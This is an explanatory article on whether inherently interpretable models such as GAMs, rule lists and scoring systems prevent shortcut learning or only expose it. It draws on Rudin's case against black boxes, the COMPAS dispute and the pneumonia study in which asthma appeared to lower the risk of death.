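# Do inherently interpretable models prevent shortcut learning or only expose it?

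## What are interpretable models, and what is a shortcut?

An inherently interpretable model is a predictive model whose whole calculation a person can read directly, without a second model to explain it. It is also called an "interpretable model" or a "glass-box model". Most such models work on tables, with one row for each patient, defendant or loan applicant, one column for each recorded fact (an input), and a last column for the outcome to predict. Training the model means choosing, from all the versions its form allows, the one that best reproduces the outcomes in the table. People made interpretable models by hand long before machine learning, and *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) traces them back to a parole model of 1928. Algorithms that learn them from data, often with accuracy close to that of much more complicated models, are more recent.

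Supporters recommend interpretable models for medicine, criminal justice and lending partly because a complicated model may predict well for a bad reason that nobody can see. Critics answer that an interpretable model learns from the same data and so picks up the same bad reasons. The dispute is hard to follow without a definition of "interpretable", but Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, find no universal consensus on one. They do find broad agreement that rules, scores, regressions and decision trees qualify while they stay small. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024), in *DNAMite*, set a stricter requirement that a collection of simple plots describe the model completely.

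### Generalized additive models

The kind of model that passes this test most clearly is the generalized additive model, or GAM. It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of "yes". The function $g$ converts that probability to a scale where adding makes sense, normally the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The number $b_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the prediction. In ordinary logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists the explainable boosting machine (EBM) among the modern versions of this model. An EBM's curves come from boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

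In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of pneumonia patients, about one in ten of whom had died. A 10% risk is −2.197 in log-odds, so every prediction starts there. Take a patient of 86 with a fever above 41.5°C. The age curve adds 0.35 at 86, and the temperature curve adds about 1.0 for a fever that high. If every other term happens to be zero, the total is

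$$-2.197 + 0.35 + 1.0 = -0.847, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.847}} \approx 0.30$$

or a 30% risk of death. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, the age term is −0.27 and the risk comes out at about 19%. A full point of log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting place: it takes a 10% risk to 23%, and a 50% risk to 73%.

These readings depend on a convention for where each curve's zero lies. If the whole age curve is raised by one point and the whole temperature curve is lowered by one point, both graphs change but every prediction stays the same. To remove this ambiguity, Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data. A positive height then means "riskier than average", and an editor can delete a whole curve without changing the baseline.

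Some effects do not add up so neatly. In the pneumonia data cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients, which no pair of separate curves for age and cancer can express. The remedy is to add terms for pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

A reader can view each pairwise term as a heat map. The pneumonia data has 46 inputs, which allow 1,035 pairs. Caruana and colleagues first fitted a curve for each input, then looked for pairs that explained the remaining error and kept ten. A reader can therefore see the entire model in 56 plots.

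### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a short, ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) learned one from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The complete model has three rules, which in order predict a new offence within two years for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no new offence for everyone else.

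A scoring system is a linear model that is sparse, meaning it uses few inputs, and has small whole-number points. Doctors use one called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. A man of 78 with hypertension and diabetes scores 3, which a table converts to a risk of 5.9%. The risks in the table range from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS2, but an algorithm can also choose the points for a scoring system.

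To learn either kind of model, the algorithm searches for the one that minimises

$$\text{training error} + \lambda \times \text{model size}$$

For a rule list, the error is the fraction of training rows that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty per rule, in units of error. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training rows to be worth adding. An empty list, which gives everyone the more common answer, is wrong on at most half of the rows, so the total penalty of an optimal list can't exceed one half, which limits it to 50 rules at $\lambda = 0.01$. For a risk score, Ustun and Rudin define the size as the number of inputs with nonzero points and replace the error rate with the logistic loss, which penalizes a confident wrong prediction more than a hesitant one. In both cases, a larger $\lambda$ gives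 a shorter model that fits the training data less well. The objective includes only these error and size terms, unless the developer adds constraints.

### Black boxes and post-hoc explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks are black boxes because they are so complex. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, is a black box because its formula is secret. Rudin infers from its documentation that the formula would be readable if the company released it.

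A post-hoc explanation is a summary or approximation of a black box's behaviour, computed after training. Two common methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe two links: the explanation approximates the model, and the model approximates the world. One can check the first link by comparing the explanation with the model, and the second by comparing the predictions with the outcomes. Neither check establishes whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. An interpretable model removes the first link because it is its own description, but it is still an approximation of the world.

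### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails in the setting where people will use the model, or for the decision they want it to support. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing once the layout changed. It had learned positions, although it could also have told the training pictures apart by shape or, because the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels.

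The usual test of a model could not have caught this. Developers score the model on held-out data, a random part of their data that they set aside before training. This reveals overfitting, where a model has memorised quirks of particular rows, but it does not reveal a shortcut, because a random split copies the misleading pattern into both parts.

Geirhos and colleagues recount that a network for detecting pneumonia on X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to predict the disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the scans come from hospital A, where 80% show pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 10% do. The rule "pneumonia if the scan has A's token" is right 85% of the time, both in training and on held-out scans. A model that examined the lungs and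 was right 80% of the time everywhere would score lower. If the rate at hospital A fell to 10%, the token rule would be right only half of the time.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on the whole training domain but is simpler. Two rules that agree on every input a source can produce will get the same score on any test from that source, however large. If they agree only on most inputs, as in the hospital example, either may score higher on held-out data.

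To tell the rules apart, a tester needs data in which the cue doesn't match the right answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a test of this type for robots that follow verbal instructions. The ordinary evaluation pairs each task with the same visual cue as in training. The harder one pairs it with a different task's cue, so a robot that follows the cue attempts the wrong task. Testers can build such an evaluation only if they already suspect the cue.

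Crossed data are a deliberate case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that under such a shift, inputs that used to predict well may become irrelevant or misleading. The problem also occurs outside image data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equally strong held-out scores can behave very differently in deployment, and its examples include clinical risk prediction from electronic health records.

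Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut also depends on what the model is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, so the background helps predict the label. Using the background is a shortcut if the user wants to classify birds by their own features, but it is appropriate if the user wants to classify them by habitat.

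A related idea is the confounded effect, an association that another factor wholly or partly produces. In the textbook case, that factor is a common cause of two variables, and their association disappears once the analyst adjusts for it (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026, *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*). The factor can also be the treatment that a group received, as when asthma seems to protect pneumonia patients because hospitals treat asthmatics more aggressively. Machine-learning authors often call any misleading input a "confounder", as *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) does, but it is useful to distinguish confounded effects from shortcuts. A hospital can safely use a confounded effect if it only wants to forecast deaths under its present care. The same effect becomes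 a shortcut when the hospital uses the forecast to decide who gets that care. A shortcut can also arise without a common cause in nature. For example, a photographer's signature may appear only on the waterbird pictures because of how somebody gathered them.

Domain knowledge means facts about the subject, or about how the data arose, that are missing from the table. The care that patients received is one example, because the pneumonia table had no column for it.

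### Preventing, exposing and repairing

Writers on interpretable models often make several claims together. Caruana and colleagues say that their model allows surprising patterns "to be recognized and removed". Rudin imagines a world in which every black box has an equally accurate interpretable replacement. She writes that people there would identify flaws they could not see before, and that perhaps they could prevent some poor decisions. Vidal and Ferry credit transparency with helping to detect and debug errors. These writers make at least three different claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: that interpretability helps people find flaws, correct them, and prevent poor decisions.

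The claim that a readable form *prevents* shortcuts is about what training produces, so researchers can test it without anyone reading the model. They can plant a shortcut in a dataset, train an interpretable model and a black box on the same data, and measure whether the interpretable model relies on the shortcut less.

Whether an interpretable model exposes a shortcut depends on people as well as the model. The model's reliance on the shortcut has to be visible in a curve, a rule or a point score, and someone has to look at it and recognise it as a fault. Interpretable models have an advantage here only if people recognise shortcuts more often with them than with a black box and a post-hoc explanation.

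A model's readable form lets people *repair* a shortcut only if deleting the rule or redrawing the curve stops the model from relying on that shortcut and makes it perform better in the setting that matters.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. A model might learn every shortcut in its data and still display them all. A curve might show a fault plainly, but deleting the curve might achieve little because another column carries the same information. Repair does not require a readable model. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to correct a neural network for the asthma problem, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, and anyone who already knows about the problem could use them.

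## Why do advocates want interpretable models to replace black boxes?

Advocates most often cite an argument by Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, whose article was published in its final form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, treat a patient or grant a loan, developers should train interpretable models from the start instead of training black boxes and explaining them afterwards.

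### Rudin's argument

Advocates start with accuracy, because if interpretable models predicted much worse than black boxes, a court or hospital that switched to them would make more wrong decisions. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past arrests. She reports that logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well on such tables as neural networks and boosted trees, once someone has prepared the data properly. Pixels and sound samples are different because a model first has to build its own features from them.

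Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team instead made significant gains when it interpreted the results, found mistakes in the data or in its assumptions about how the data arose, and reprocessed the data. She also cites a 2018 contest on credit scoring. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

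Rudin hypothesizes that many datasets allow an accurate interpretable model, because a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many models of quite different forms may score within a small margin of the best, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The hypothesis doesn't guarantee that any particular dataset has such a model.

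She then argues that if an explanation reproduced a black box's calculation exactly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of a black box's behavior is lost in its explanations. They took each input's effect from an explanation, added the effects together, and compared the totals with the black box's predictions on new data. Across 13 real datasets, SHAP explanations accounted for about 80% of the variance in the predictions and LIME explanations for 54%. Some of the loss comes from adding the effects, which leaves out interactions between inputs. But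 a person who reads one plot per input also misses those interactions, and could have gotten the same plots from a GAM.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the secret reoffending score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias, partly because of a regression that approximated COMPAS scores from a few variables. In that regression, which treated the effect of age as linear, being black raised the score even after adjustment for age and criminal history.

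Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested that assumption without access to the formula. According to the vendor's guide, a COMPAS score is a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. If so, the lowest scores at each age should belong to people with no criminal history whose first arrest is the current one, and those scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. They formed a bent line instead. Rudin and colleagues estimated that ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by 0.56, but ageing from 55 to 65 lowers it by only 0.21.

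A straight line fitted to such a curve underestimates the scores of the youngest defendants. If black defendants are more often very young, their scores will tend to sit above the line, and a regression that includes race will attribute the difference to race. COMPAS may still depend on race in some other way, and Rudin and colleagues call their reconstruction a conjecture that only the vendor could confirm. But the episode suggests that a post-hoc explanation can point to a shortcut the black box doesn't use.

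Advocates also see benefits in the day-to-day use of interpretable models. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the formula were open, a judge would see the omission. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, add that a judge who knows how many points age and past crimes contribute can use those points to decide how much weight to give facts outside the database, such as progress in a drug treatment programme. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical errors. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, and the errors are independent, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

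### A three-rule list beside a secret score

Rudin's main example is a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from data from Broward County, Florida. She compares it with COMPAS, which she says uses more than 130 factors.

The vendor, equivant, disputes that number. Its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a January 2018 study, says that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the 137 questionnaire items are "needs factors", which are not used to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137. The two sides may be counting different things, since the formula combines groups of answers into subscales and then adds up the subscales. If the score uses 26 items, the chance of at least one clerical error falls from 73% to about 23%, which weakens that part of Rudin's case but does not remove it.

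| | CORELS rule list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Predict arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for anyone aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences, and for anyone with more than 3 priors; otherwise predict no arrest | Secret formula that gives a score from 1 to 10 |
| Information used | Age, sex, prior offences | Answers from a 137-item questionnaire; the number that affect the risk score is in dispute |
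| Origin | Algorithm trained on Florida records | Experts, drawing on surveys and criminological theory |
| Access | Free and public | Licensed software |
| Mean accuracy over ten test sets | 66.5% | 66.0% |

The accuracy figures come from Angelino and colleagues, who counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so the half-point difference isn't meaningful. The two models also made similar errors, wrongly flagging black defendants much more often than white ones. The readable list did not avoid this disparity, but anyone can see that age, sex and prior offences are the only inputs behind it.

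The data also contain an error that no reader could find by inspecting the three rules. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) examined the files that ProPublica released and that many researchers have used since. To measure reoffending within two years, an analyst should keep only people whose first COMPAS screening was at least two years before the records end. ProPublica applied this cutoff to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. As a result, the two-year file held over 40% more reoffenders than it should have, and its reoffending rate was 45.1% instead of 36.2%. If Angelino and colleagues trained on that file as published, they fitted their rule list to data that overstated reoffending.

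Rudin and colleagues argue that people can criticise the CORELS list because they can see what it computes. They do not recommend using the list in court.

### Does the accuracy premise still hold?

COMPAS is a weak test of whether simple models can match complex ones, because it is secret but probably not complex. According to Rudin and colleagues, the vendor has described it as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. Showing that simple models can match complex ones requires comparisons with modern machine learning.

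*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats a common claim that EBMs are about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a widely used system of boosted trees. Selbæk and Hammer found a small gap between a simpler kind of GAM and black boxes. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, a GAM with smooth curves scored 0.900, and a linear model scored 0.883. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the GAM would put about 100 in the wrong order and the average black box about 83. Using curves instead of straight lines closed half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions, which their GAM did not include.

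These numbers could understate or overstate the gap. The best of the four black boxes on a given dataset would beat their average, but a GAM with pairwise terms might narrow the gap. The datasets were also small, with 270 to 5,404 rows.

A newer rival is the tabular foundation model, a large neural network that developers train in advance on many tables. The best known, TabPFN, was trained entirely on synthetic tables and can make predictions on a new table without further training. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models by their errors on small regression datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten inputs. TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.63, followed by an EBM at 2.26 and XGBoost at 3.30. A linear model, a decision tree and another GAM all ranked below 4. Average ranks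 show which models tend to have smaller errors, but not how much smaller.

The EBM in that comparison included four extra terms for important interactions, which Jia and colleagues found by searching TabPFN's predictions. They used the black box as a research tool and the readable model to make the predictions, an approach Rudin also accepts. Others have tried to build a foundation model whose results are readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes in a table and produces the shape functions of a GAM in a single pass.

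The premise is weakest where many inputs interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) accepts that GAMs lose performance on such data, though it finds them competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, endorse the preference for interpretable models but say that simple scores and rules may lack accuracy on complex medical data. For genomic data and images, they suggest alternatives such as deep kernel models, which pass the inputs through a neural network before comparing cases. No one can read the whole calculation of such a model, so gaining accuracy this way means accepting a looser meaning of "interpretable".

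On small tabular datasets, recent evidence supports the claim that interpretable models often perform almost as well as black boxes, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they lose nothing. Whether a loss of 0.017 in AUC matters depends on the decision the model is used for and on where the black box's advantage comes from. Some of that advantage could come from shortcuts that hold in the test data but fail in use.

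### The proposed mandate and the law

Rudin uses the accuracy premise to propose a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The burden would fall on the companies that sell black boxes, and she suggests that selling one when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. Since a company can't easily charge for each use of a formula that fits on an index card, she proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She expects the rule to exclude commercial recidivism models and perhaps some credit scores, and warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies out of useful work.

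Her weaker proposal would let organisations deploy black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. To comply, they would at least have to try those methods, and a buyer could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the opacity.

Both proposals depend on how performance is measured. On ordinary held-out data, a shortcut raises a model's score, so a black box that relied more heavily on the shortcut could appear more accurate than an interpretable model and escape the mandate. To catch shortcuts, a regulator would also have to require tests on data from other places or periods.

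The legal rules that Rudin and her co-authors discuss require much less than either proposal. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2019, Rudin read the regulation as requiring at most an explanation, not an interpretable model, and as leaving unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Her reading predates the EU's 2024 AI Act, so it is not a guide to European law in late 2026.

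In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's challenge to COMPAS, reasoning that the score was only advisory and that judges were free to discount it. The court left the model secret but required a written warning in any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. Rudin and colleagues quote the warning, which says that the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the score weighs its factors. They also quote the law professor Brandon Garrett, who points out that a judge in this position understands the calculation no better than the defence does. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists what defendants lose because of this secrecy, including a way to check that the score used correct inputs.

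### Objections and replies

Vendors object that secrecy protects their investment and that people would game a published formula. Rudin replies that academics and charities would build models for public purposes without licence fees, and that a well-designed score should reward the behaviour it measures. Someone who raises their credit score by becoming more creditworthy does no harm. This second reply is weaker when a score contains shortcuts, because people could change the shortcut without changing the risk.

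Another proposal is to keep the black box and tell each person what would have changed the result. For example, a loan applicant might be told that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that there are usually several such changes, and the lender doesn't know which is easiest for the applicant. One person could save more, while another could more easily find a better-paid job. This advice also doesn't show how the model treats everyone else, which someone looking for shortcuts would need to know.

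According to Rudin and colleagues, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova argues in her commentary *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* that a simple model may do no more than a black box to reveal bias that comes from unrepresentative data. They reply that a readable model would often make bias much easier to find, and ask whether ProPublica would have investigated COMPAS at all if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history. Their reply addresses a different concern, because an open formula settles whether race is an input, while Chouldechova was asking about the data behind the formula. Barenstein's discovery supports her, since he found the missing cutoff by studying how ProPublica had built its files.

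Philosophers have questioned whether people need to understand a model to trust it. People relied on microscopes before they understood the optics. According to computational reliabilism, people can likewise trust a computer method if it produces correct results most of the time. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) develop this view for astronomy in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. They would trust an opaque method if its training data cover a wide range of realistic possibilities, its users keep track of possible biases, and it has passed tests in areas that other methods have already explored. In new areas, its results must also agree with those of independent methods. When these conditions hold, they see little reason to demand interpretability.

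One of their examples shows how a test can catch a shortcut without anyone inspecting the network. Researchers trained a network to estimate how much matter the universe contains from the properties of a single simulated galaxy, and it came within about 10% of the right answer. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, but the researchers could not easily tell what it had learned instead.

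The conditions are harder to meet in medicine and justice. Astronomers can often run a second method on the same observations, but doctors cannot observe what would have happened to a patient without the treatment they received, and judges cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Doboszewski and Elder themselves limit trust to settings with independent checks. Reliability also does not address some of Rudin's concerns, because a judge can't combine outside facts with a score on an unknown scale, even a reliable one.

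### Prevention, exposure or repair?

Most of Rudin's argument supports the claim that interpretable models expose faults. She says that bias is easier to detect and debate in them, and believes an interpretable model would have revealed that an X-ray network was responding to the word "portable" on the image. Her best evidence is the electrical grid project, where the team found false assumptions by interpreting results. Correcting the data then improved the predictions, so the project is also her best evidence that interpretability helps people fix faults. Rudin and colleagues make a similar claim about COMPAS. If its formula assumes that risk always falls with age, and patterns of crime by age have since changed, outsiders could check and correct an open formula more easily than a secret one.

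Her points about clerical errors and facts outside the database are about using a score correctly, and they would hold even if the model contained no shortcuts.

Rudin says little to support the claim that interpretable models prevent shortcut learning, and one of her arguments counts against it. Some developers prefer black boxes because they seem to uncover hidden patterns. Rudin answers that if a pattern is important enough for a black box to exploit, an interpretable model might also find and use it. The same must be true of misleading patterns. Where a shortcut predicts well, an interpretable model could match a black box's accuracy by learning the shortcut. Rudin also writes that confounding "haunts" a vast number of datasets, particularly medical ones, and she never claims that using an interpretable model removes it.

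Rudin comes closest to an argument for prevention in her definition of interpretability, which includes models that must obey known facts about their subject. A developer might require, for example, that predicted risk never falls as some input rises. Such a constraint can rule out a shortcut before training, but it depends on someone knowing the fact, and developers can put the same constraint on some black boxes. Rudin acknowledges that building an interpretable model takes domain expertise, both to decide what "interpretable" means in a given field and to construct the inputs. When many models fit the data equally well, she sees no way to choose a single best one without further guidance from someone who knows the subject.

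## What did interpretable models reveal in hospital data?

The best-known case of people finding a shortcut by reading a model comes from the mid-1990s, when researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home. The researchers therefore wanted to identify patients who could safely stay at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal tool as a model that needs only a few facts about the patient and that a doctor can calculate on paper.

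### The asthma rule

The larger of the project's two datasets covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. From more than 250 recorded facts, medical experts chose 46 that they knew or suspected to affect the risk of death (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). Asthma was one of the 46. All the patients were inpatients, and the outcome to predict was death in hospital.

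One method the project tried, a rule learner, generated several hundred rules from the records of 9,847 patients, such as "if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program then selected a subset of these rules. When the selected rules disagreed about a patient, a vote decided the prediction, with stronger rules given more weight. Ambrosino and colleagues could set how much worse it was to label a dying patient low-risk than to label a survivor high-risk. When they made the first mistake 30 times worse, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those patients died. This death rate of about 1% was roughly what the project's clinicians were willing to accept.

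Rich Caruana worked on the project's neural networks as a graduate student. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), he recalls that the rule learner unexpectedly linked asthma to a lower risk of death among people with pneumonia. The team asked the doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger for anyone with pneumonia but, after some thought, said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk from the start, and this care works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

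Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, but in the 2017 account the doctors mention this only as a possibility. The explanation was a judgement from experience, because the 46 inputs did not include patients' treatment.

The rule probably came from the larger dataset, because the 35 rules that Cooper and colleagues (2005) learned from the smaller one use 22 variables, apparently none of them asthma. If it did come from the larger dataset, admission to hospital can't by itself explain why the asthmatics did better, since every patient in that dataset was admitted. The asthmatics must have arrived earlier, received better treatment, or been less ill to begin with. They could have been less ill if doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but sent other mild cases home. The asthmatics in the data would then have a lower death rate even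 if every inpatient received the same care.

Under any of these explanations, the rule describes the data correctly and is dangerous for the project's purpose. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) treats the case as a mismatch between the outcome in the records and the quantity that the hospital wanted to know, which was the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. The two quantities can be written as

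$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's record, usual care}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's record, same care for all})$$

A model trained on hospital records estimates patients' risk under the care they actually received, but the decision to send someone home depends on their risk under home care. In an invented example, 20% of asthmatics would die at home but only 5% die under the intensive treatment they normally get, while other patients have a 12% risk at home and a 10% risk on an ordinary ward. The model would learn risks of 5% and 10%, and so rank the asthmatics as the safest patients to send home, where their risk is four times higher than predicted. Its predictions would match held-out records from the same hospitals, so the usual test would not reveal the error.

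The researchers understood the general problem without needing the rules. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that relying on a model trained only on inpatients means assuming that low-risk hospital patients would do no worse at home. They planned to check this on the project's other dataset, which included outpatients. But their warning was about the dataset as a whole, while the asthma rule identified a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false.

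### Why the team rejected the neural networks

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, while logistic regression reached 0.77. At those values, the network would misrank about 140 of every 1,000 pairs of patients, and logistic regression about 230. That is a large difference for a hospital deciding whom to admit.

The gap seems to come from the smaller dataset, which held 2,287 patients from five medical institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. Cooper and colleagues (2005) trained 11 models on part of it to predict "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. The best was a neural network trained to predict other facts at the same time, including how long patients stayed in hospital and whether they were treated there or at home. These facts are unknown when a patient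 arrives, so they could not be inputs. Learning to predict them still helped the network estimate how ill a patient was. But predicting a patient's care does not separate the effect of that care from the patient's underlying risk, so this technique did not protect against errors like the asthma rule.

The networks outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on this dataset. They had each method select between 10% and 60% of the patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those died. The methods' error rates were always within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that a future study would need at least 27,000 patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other methods.

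The team decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. They worried that the networks might have learned other patterns like the asthma effect that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. The asthma effect itself was not the decisive reason, since the team knew several ways to correct a network for it. Logistic regression had also learned the effect, but as a negative weight on asthma that anyone could see and change.

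The team inferred the networks' asthma effect from the rule learner's result, not by examining a network. In 2015 Caruana and his colleagues wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned it, but he wrote "probably" in his slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017). The inference is reasonable, because a flexible model that predicts well is likely to use a real pattern in its training data. Cooper and colleagues (1997) noted that it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, but the team could have tested for the effect without doing so, by giving the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. With only 46 inputs, they could have repeated this for each one and might have found other suspicious effects.

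The rule-based models were not easy to read either. On the larger dataset, they had 90 to 427 rules, with an average of 204. A person could understand any single rule, but to work out how the model treated a particular asthmatic patient, they had to add up the votes of every rule that applied. Vidal and Ferry report a standard under which rules count as interpretable as long as they stay small, and these models were borderline at best by that standard.

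The rules also left out patterns in the data. According to Caruana, the rule learner found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although a later model trained on the same records showed that both appeared to protect patients. The rule learner kept a rule only if it was strong enough and covered at least one patient whom the earlier rules had missed, so it could easily drop a weaker pattern. A neural network has no such filter, so the team was right to suspect that the networks had learned more than the rules showed. A reader who had checked every rule would still not have known what else was in the data.

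### The same patients, twenty years later

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with pairwise terms to the same 14,199 patients, keeping the original split into training and test sets. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for a form of boosted trees. The differences are small, but on this dataset the readable model was no less accurate than the black boxes tested.

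The asthma effect reappeared in the new model, which also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. These two effects had gone unnoticed in the earlier study. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had lower risks because, like asthma patients, they receive earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed to investigate further before deciding whether to remove or edit the two terms.

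The explanation for the chest pain effect depends on what the column recorded. In his 2017 talk, Caruana suggests that people with a history of chest pain or heart disease are already in contact with doctors and so get help quickly. But the list of inputs published in 1997 labels the same column *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain that comes with breathing and can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. Such pain might still bring patients to hospital early, but it doesn't imply that they were already seeing a doctor about their heart. The graph shows the size of the effect but not which explanation is correct.

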